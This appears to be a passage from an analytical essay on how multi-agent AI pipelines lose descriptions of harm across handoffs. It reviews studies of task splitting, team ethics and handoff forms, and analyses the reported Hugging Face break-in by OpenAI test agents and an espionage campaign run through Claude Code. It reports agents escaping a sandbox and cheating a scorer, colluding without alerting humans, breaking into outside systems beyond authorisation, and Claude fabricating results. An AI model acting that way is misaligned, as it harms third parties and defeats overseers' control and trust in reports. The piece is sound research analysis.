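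The users in these tasks have no harmful intention for the orchestrator to hide from the subagent, unlike an attacker who splits a forbidden request into innocent pieces. The teacher wants to give feedback, and the user with the bad connection wants it fixed. Ding and colleagues write that splitting the task obscures "user intent", but "context" better describes what the subagent loses. In one of their examples, Sonnet receives the original instruction, recognises an email as a phishing attempt and refuses to download the attached script. When the orchestrator breaks the same job into small steps, Sonnet downloads the script and runs it.

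This is mainly a failure to pass purposes down the chain, combined with replacing one description with another. For example, "following the instructions in an unexpected email" becomes "opening a file and running it". Both descriptions are true, but only the first suggests that someone may be deceiving the user.

Agents respond to a description of harm when the instruction includes it. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the tasks to ask openly for the harmful result, agents carried out far fewer of them. When Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone, nearly all their refusals came at the first step, and they seldom reconsidered later even when the danger was still on the screen. In the team, the orchestrator made almost all the refusals, before it had delegated anything. The survival formula allows for an agent that rediscovers a missing description, but these results suggest that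 rediscovery can be rare even when the evidence is in front of the agent.

Keeping the description does not always prevent a harmful act. Opus 4.5 identified one site as a sports betting and gambling website and then wrote a trading strategy guide for it. In another task, it read out an abusive message word for word and forwarded it. No handoff had removed the information that made these acts harmful.

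### Joining the subtasks together again

If each subagent sees too little of the task, showing one agent all the parts should help. Ding and colleagues tested this on 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused when working alone and that the team with GPT-5 as orchestrator had never refused. They joined the orchestrator's subtasks into one text and gave it to Sonnet. In a further test, they showed Sonnet the joined subtasks and the opening screenshot, asked it to work out what the user had wanted, and used its answer as the instruction.

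| What Sonnet received | Tasks with a harmful result |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All the subtasks joined together | 79.1% |
| An instruction reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

The original instruction produced some harm because Sonnet's refusals vary from run to run, and it did not refuse some tasks that it had refused every time before. Ding and colleagues measured this baseline instead of assuming it was zero. But they had also selected tasks that the team of agents never refused, so the size of the gap does not tell us what would happen across all 300 tasks.

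Sonnet usually missed the danger even when it read the subtasks together, because the orchestrator had already replaced the description that would have alerted it in every subtask. The result shows that these harms did not arise simply from combining the subtasks. If they had, an agent that read the subtasks together could have seen the danger.

Another possibility is that detailed steps look like a plan that somebody has already checked. An agent told exactly which button to click may be less inclined to ask whether it should click it. The reconstructed instructions are some evidence against this, since they were more general and did no better. But Sonnet wrote them from the subtasks and may have presented the dangerous steps as part of what the user wanted. A clearer test would add one sentence of context to the joined subtasks, such as "The user received this email unexpectedly", and leave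 every step unchanged.

### The size of a subtask

Ding and colleagues then varied how much work the orchestrator handed over at a time by changing the number of actions allowed in each subtask while keeping the total at 20. They chose 80 tasks that had produced harm in at least one earlier run, with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Sonnet as the subagent.

| Actions per subtask | Turns for the orchestrator | Refusals by orchestrator | Refusals by subagent |
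|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The orchestrator had the user's instruction in all four conditions, so access to the instruction cannot explain the difference. Ding and colleagues think the difference comes from what the orchestrator has to write. To delegate the whole job at once, it must write a plan such as "log in to the bank and transfer funds", which makes the danger easier to recognise. If it delegates two actions at a time, it can write "type username". On this explanation, small subtasks remove the description of the harm from the orchestrator's own plan before any subagent could miss it.

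With the largest subtasks, the orchestrator also sometimes changed the job instead of refusing it. One user asked the agent to follow the steps in an email that said his account was frozen. Following them would have meant entering a secret recovery phrase on a fraudulent website. The orchestrator told the subagent to report the email as phishing and not to click anything in it. In the task with the dangerous command, it told the subagent to paste the command without running it. Ding and colleagues saw no such changes with the smallest subtasks.

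Of the three studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether longer chains lose more descriptions, because it varies the number of handoffs while keeping the tasks and models the same. But the subtasks get smaller as the number of handoffs grows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more handoffs from the effect of smaller subtasks. It also measures refusals rather than what readers could recover from the last handoff. The remedy is limited too, since even with one large subtask the orchestrator refused fewer than one task in five, although every task had already led to harm at least once.

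### Teams working for a client

The users in Ding and colleagues' tasks want nothing harmful. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks in which a client's business goal conflicts with other people's interests. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results concern its model Claude Opus 4.1.

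Ten of the 12 tasks ask a consultancy for a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based them on cases in which American federal agencies penalised companies. One client is a bank that wants more profit from lending and says its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities. In the team, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst email one another, and one of them writes the proposal. For comparison, a single agent receives a list of the same kinds of roles and simulates the discussion on its own.

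Seven language models from different companies scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for ethics, using criteria from the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Proposals from single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of this gap came from refusals, which the graders gave nearly full marks. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations.

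Language models might give good marks to cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which proposals came from teams, and they were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and teams' proposals averaged 0.38. This gap is 0.87 standard deviations, half the 1.74 found when language models rated the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not specialists in ethics, so the ratings support the claim that a gap exists but not a precise estimate of its size.

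### What the transcripts show

Given the bank's request, one agent working alone refused to help target vulnerable people and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education. A team of agents proposed concentrating on postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, and preparing documents to defend this to regulators. Shen and colleagues read the teams' messages to find out how such proposals came about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. When the agents with broad roles emailed their concerns, the others ignored them and later left those agents out of messages.

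In these exchanges, an agent recognised the harm and described it to others, who dropped the warning before it reached the final proposal. No space limit forced them to drop it, so this differs from the bank study, where information was lost in summarising. Their behaviour looks more like that of the superiors who did not want to know, though the agents may just have been concentrating on the messages that helped with their own work. In other cases, the proposal reflected the concern in extra wording about compliance but kept the harmful recommendation.

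A software task provides the clearest example of one description replacing another. The client wants a program that recommends 50 news articles and attracts as many views as possible, with very little misinformation. The false articles attract more views, so the two aims conflict. In one run, a team's written guide gives reducing misinformation as a goal, but its program ranks articles by this score:

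```
priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence
```

The articles most likely to be false therefore come first. They made up 88 per cent of this team's recommendations, against 20 per cent for the single agent in the matching run. One agent had written the guide and another the ranking code. The formula would suit a list of articles for moderators to check, where the worst should come first, so the word "priority" may have misled the agent that wrote the formula. If so, the word had much the same effect as "the highest-ranked five" in the tenancy case.

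The transcripts do not show that lost descriptions caused the whole gap. The teams also did better on the client's business goals, and Shen and colleagues had designed the tasks so that business success and ethics conflicted. A team that searches more widely for profitable solutions will find more harmful ones even if every agent knows what it is doing. In a task about treating suspected sepsis on a limited budget, for example, teams tried a wider range of methods than single agents and found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases. To separate the effects of wider search and lost descriptions, the researchers would have to record which descriptions each message contained, as Li and Wang did.

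Shen and colleagues conclude that teams of agents tend to drop limits that nobody writes into a subtask, and that in their experiment the dropped limit was an ethical one. They did not report whether teams dropped other kinds of unwritten limits equally often, so their results do not show that descriptions of an act as harmful are especially likely to be lost.

In a sample of 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the gap did not depend strongly on size or structure. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, against about 0.95 for a single agent. This is consistent with most of the loss happening when the work is first divided. With the newer Opus 4.5, however, scores fell as the number of agents rose. Neither result directly measures the effect of chain length, because eight programmers may each be one handoff away from the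 same manager.

### Stronger models

In the bank study, Qwen and gpt-4.1-mini differ so much that the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice between a pipeline and an orchestrator. Shen and colleagues made a more careful comparison by repeating their tasks with Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher single agents scored than teams for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
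|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Treating sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two settings. In the third, it improved both by the same amount, so the gap did not change. A stronger model can therefore reduce the harm a team does without reducing what the team loses by dividing the work.

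The pattern also differs between companies' models. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but little or no gap with two OpenAI models. The smaller gaps aren't evidence that the OpenAI teams kept their harm descriptions, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, which left little room for a team to score lower, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send properly formatted emails.

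None of the three studies tested a Claude or GPT model newer than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. *AppSci-Bench* gives some evidence about later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Its orchestrators left exact field names out of their instructions to subagents in about 10 per cent of attempts. The problem was worse for weaker models and absent in the strongest. With the optional self-improvement stage turned off, Opus 5 scored 55.7 per cent when the work was divided between an orchestrator and subagents, and 51.7 per cent in Anthropic's own coding software.

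This is encouraging, but it concerns details that the subagent needed for its task. An orchestrator might learn to pass on every field name and still omit the fact that no court had made an order. Developers also have an obvious reason to fix omissions that make the program fail.

Better summaries will not help if the receiving agent rejects them. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, describes a subagent that correctly reported that a novel had appeared in 2016. The orchestrator had the date as 2022 and treated the subagent's answer as wrong. In another case, a website's rules blocked a subagent from opening a page. The subagent did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

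### Fewer handoffs and fixed contents

Larger subtasks made the orchestrator in Ding and colleagues' experiment more likely to refuse, and a single agent avoids handoffs. But an agent's performance can also decline as its task gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares this decline with the loss from a handoff. In its theoretical model, dividing a task among agents that each take one step works better beyond a certain length, provided that the decline eventually exceeds the loss from one handoff. The measurements come from one AI model reconciling ledgers, so they do not establish a general rule for subtask size.

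Li and Wang propose a different remedy, which is to specify what a handoff must contain, but they did not test it. The experiments by Sun and colleagues come closest to a test, although they used invented office tasks and deliberately produced handoffs under conditions likely to weaken a limit. Sun and colleagues gave 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to two versions of the receiving agent. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. After the researchers restored all four parts of the limit, no agent chose one.

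In that experiment the researchers supplied the correct contents of the form themselves, whereas a real chain would have to rely on agents to fill it in. Another of Sun and colleagues' comparisons is more realistic in this respect, because a model wrote the shortened handoffs. When the model could summarise freely over several stages, 97.2 per cent of the handoffs weakened or lost the limit, and 31.9 per cent led to a forbidden action. Requiring a fixed structure reduced these figures to 27.8 per cent and zero.

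Sun and colleagues also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the receiving agent to check whether it had authorisation. This cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. The reminder is easy to add, but it does not correct the handoff itself, so an agent further down the chain that received the same text without the reminder would be no better informed.

A form can preserve only the kinds of fact its designer thought to include. A field for conditions would have passed the need for a court order down the chain, but it would have left out one tenant's offer to pay in instalments. To include that offer, the form would also need a field for anything that counts in the person's favour, as the innocent customers in Li and Wang's bank suggest.

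## Two incidents judged by the descriptions each party acted under

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. Many of the agents had noted in their reasoning that nobody had authorised the break-in. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the people giving the instructions knew what the work was for but described it to the AI system as something harmless. An investigator can ask the same questions about both cases, though much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the answers.

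### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent attacks a target program. The agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*, by exploiting one specified flaw in the program. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, agents got out of their test environment onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, gained control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems.

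Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It describes about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

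The agents on the board tended to have impossible tasks, because the specified flaw gave no access to the flag. Some soon found a way to produce the flags without using the flaw. They did not simply submit them, because they expected a scoring program to check how each agent had got its flag. They wanted to make a forbidden solution look like a permitted one, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI was not running the check they expected, so the flags they already had would have passed. But a plan based on a false belief can still determine what someone intends, as it does for the man who thinks an official can call off an eclipse.

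OpenAI gives a different motive, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were after solutions. The accounts overlap, since of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR counted 97 interested in the scorer and 89 interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. An AI model did the counting, and the researchers had no time to check it closely, so the difference between 97 and 89 means little. A better reason to accept METR's reading is that many agents were already confident their tasks were impossible, which gave them little reason to look for solutions.

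The agents were aware of the harm description. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts on this point, but found no agent that had decided the attack was part of the test. This evidence counts against Fortune's (2026) suggestion a month earlier that the agents may not have regarded their work as cheating.

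None of the agents described the harm to a human. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three researchers, reports that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. One thought it was not its task to report exposed passwords, and others saw no easy way to report anything. The agents had no difficulty telling one another, since they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

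This evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that model. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. The transcripts are better evidence of the agents' motives than anything OpenAI could have said, but they are still the agents' own accounts of why they acted, mostly as summarised by another agent.

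### Whether OpenAI intended the attack

Attacking Hugging Face and attacking a test program were separate acts, however one counts acts. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack something, but it doesn't follow that it wanted them to attack Hugging Face. A boxing coach who tells his fighter to hit the man in the other corner does not want him to hit the referee. The case also differs from Davidson's example of a naval officer who fires one torpedo at one ship and is wrong only about which ship it is.

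The two were connected, because OpenAI had set the agents to work on the evaluation and they broke into Hugging Face to pass it. If OpenAI had left the means open, as the manager of the flats did, whether it intended the break-in would be more open to dispute. But OpenAI named the one flaw the agents could use and told them that any other approach would fail.

On the plan test, OpenAI did not intend the break-in. The company wanted to measure how well its models could exploit a given flaw, and an agent that passes by fooling the scorer spoils the measurement. This is stronger evidence than the word "unintended" in OpenAI's report, since OpenAI would be expected to use that word in any case. Hugging Face's chief executive also said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies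 say*. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim, although he had no special knowledge of OpenAI's plans.

The fact that someone benefits from a result does not show that anyone planned it. Louis benefited when he accidentally ran over the uncle he wanted dead. OpenAI likewise benefited from the break-in, which showed the company what its models could do and which it later called a "warning shot".

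OpenAI did not authorise the break-in either, since the instruction excluded it and agents understood this. Some agents on the board assigned work to others, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator, which nobody at OpenAI had appointed. METR notes that agents may have taken such messages for instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

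Training raises a harder question about authority, which depends on what a principal does as well as what it says. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating while training the models involved. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. The reward was for producing a matching program, but training strengthens whatever the agent did to earn it, under every description, including "copying the answer from a place it was not supposed to reach".

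The transcripts indicate that training, whatever it had done to the agents' habits, had not led them to believe they had permission to attack outsiders. An employer who forbids a shortcut but pays a bonus whenever someone takes it gives his staff reason to doubt that he means the rule. If the agents had similarly concluded that OpenAI tolerated such attacks, there would be a good argument that it had authorised one by its conduct.

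### What people at OpenAI knew

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, after a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
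- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used.
- On 7 July, the cyber evaluations resumed. The next day agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI changed the settings before it resumed, unlike a manager who repeats her instruction with the same settings, and the agents got out through a different flaw. That makes it very hard to say that anyone at OpenAI foresaw the break-in as a virtual certainty.

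Recklessness is a more serious charge, and it depends on which risk people were aware of. By 7 July some of them knew that agents could get out of the test environment. Perhaps none of them had thought "our agents may attack another company", but that risk is easy to infer from the first when the agents' job is to attack software and their safeguards are off. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own chronology to judge whether it was unreasonable to resume after two days of repairs.

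OpenAI also states that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July. Yet responders had identified a board on 27 June. If both statements are right, the most important description did not get from one group of employees to another, even with no AI agent in between.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These are different faults, because someone who saw a sign and failed to act on it cannot claim ignorance of it. Neither is wilful blindness, which requires a deliberate step to avoid finding out, and the two reports of August 2026 describe no such step. OpenAI could have learned more, though. It estimates that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security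 team more than a day before the breach.

| The Hugging Face incident | |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI asked for | An attack on a test program through one specified flaw |
| What the agents took themselves to be doing | Finding out how to get past the scorer, by means they knew were outside the task |
| What they did | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and data |
| What OpenAI intended | The attack on the test program |
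| What it authorised | The same attack, through the specified flaw only |
| What it foresaw | Some cheating; some staff also knew that agents had reached the internet |
| What it could have learned | What the agents were planning, more than a day ahead, by monitoring their reasoning |

OpenAI is therefore responsible for the break-in mainly under a different description of its own conduct, namely running agents that could attack software, with safeguards off, in an environment that agents had recently escaped. It chose to run them that way, and some of its staff knew about the escapes.

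### What the lawsuits say OpenAI knew

Several parties have since sued OpenAI, and they disagree about what it knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed a complaint dated 29 September 2026 under California's computer crime law. The complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access.

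California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Turkish summary of his statement in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate controls and calls the attack foreseeable. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, alleges several dozen hacks by OpenAI's agents, "all without the Defendants' knowledge", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

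The word "knowingly" applies to different descriptions in the two California suits. The non-profit has to show that OpenAI knew about the access to Hugging Face. OpenAI says it first found evidence connecting its agents with the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The non-profit would need to discredit that account or persuade a court that what the agents knew counts as the company's knowledge. The attorney general alleges knowledge only of how OpenAI ran its tests, which is much easier to show from the company's report.

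The non-profit also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Without it, a defendant might have used the autonomy doctrine to shift responsibility to the agents at Hugging Face, because they were unusually well informed. The law appears to rule that out, but it is not evidence that OpenAI knew anything.

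OpenAI called the non-profit's suit "completely without merit" (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). It said the attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). No court had tested California's allegations when the state sued.

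One of those allegations concerns a later event, on 20 September. IBTimes UK reports California's claim that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is true, OpenAI could hardly call the escape a surprise, since it had published a long report on the previous one.

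### Spying described as security testing

Anthropic described the other incident in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations and take confidential data. The group succeeded in a few cases. The operators presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

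| The espionage campaign | |
|---|---|
| What the operators asked for | Technical work, which they presented as security testing |
| What Claude took itself to be doing | Security testing, according to Anthropic |
| What it did | Broke into a few organisations and took data |
| What the operators intended | Breaking in and spying |
| What they authorised | The main stages of each attack |
| What they foresaw | That the targets would lose confidential data |
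| What they could have learned | Which of the results that Claude reported were false |

The last row refers to Anthropic's finding that Claude often overstated its results to the operators and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The operators had themselves misdescribed the work to Claude.

The operators intended the break-ins, since their plan required the data and they approved going further at the main decisions. They may not have intended each technical step that Claude chose, just as an investor who leaves the choice of stocks to a proxy may not intend each purchase. The demand test fails badly here because an investigator who read only the instructions would conclude that the operators intended the security test they asked for.

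Lusson gives an example of a person in Claude's position. A museum guard turns off the alarm because someone has given him a false reason to. Suppose he was told that an engineer needs to repair the wiring. If asked why he is turning off the alarm, he will sincerely say that it is for the repair. He intentionally turns off the alarm but does not intentionally help a thief. On Lusson's conditions for vicarious action, the act can still have the thief's purpose, because the guard is responding to a demand that the thief could expect him to meet.

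Unlike the smugglers' driver, who could give no purpose for his turn, the guard has a complete but false explanation of his act. This makes him less likely to ask questions, since an agent given an instruction without a purpose may notice that one is missing.

Whether technical work on a computer system is a service or a crime can depend on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. Claude could not have discovered the missing consent from the commands alone, just as the work in the tenancy case did not reveal the missing court order. OpenAI's agents did have information that Hugging Face had not consented, and most of them carried on.

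Still, a guard should not turn off an alarm for anyone with a plausible story. A thief would make the same request, so the guard ought to telephone the office first. An AI system asked to break into real organisations has similar grounds for suspicion, but it can check only if its developer has given it a way to do so. Anthropic foresaw misuse of this kind in general, because it had reported in August 2025 that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. But Anthropic was not the principal, since it did not ask for the attacks and its plans did not depend on them.

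Almost all the public evidence of what the operators and Claude were each doing comes from Anthropic, which had the operators' messages. Some independent security researchers complained that its report gave no technical evidence they could check, and China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. Anthropic also has an interest in how people understand Claude's part, because a model that believed a lie is less embarrassing to its developer than one that would have helped anyway.

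To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give the same model the same tasks in three versions: one with the false story, one with no explanation, and one stating that the owners had not agreed. If the model refused only the third, the false story had made little difference, and the model had assumed consent until told otherwise. If it also refused the second, it had relied on the story, as the guard did. If it accepted all three, it would differ from the guard, who would have left the alarm on if he had known about the thief.
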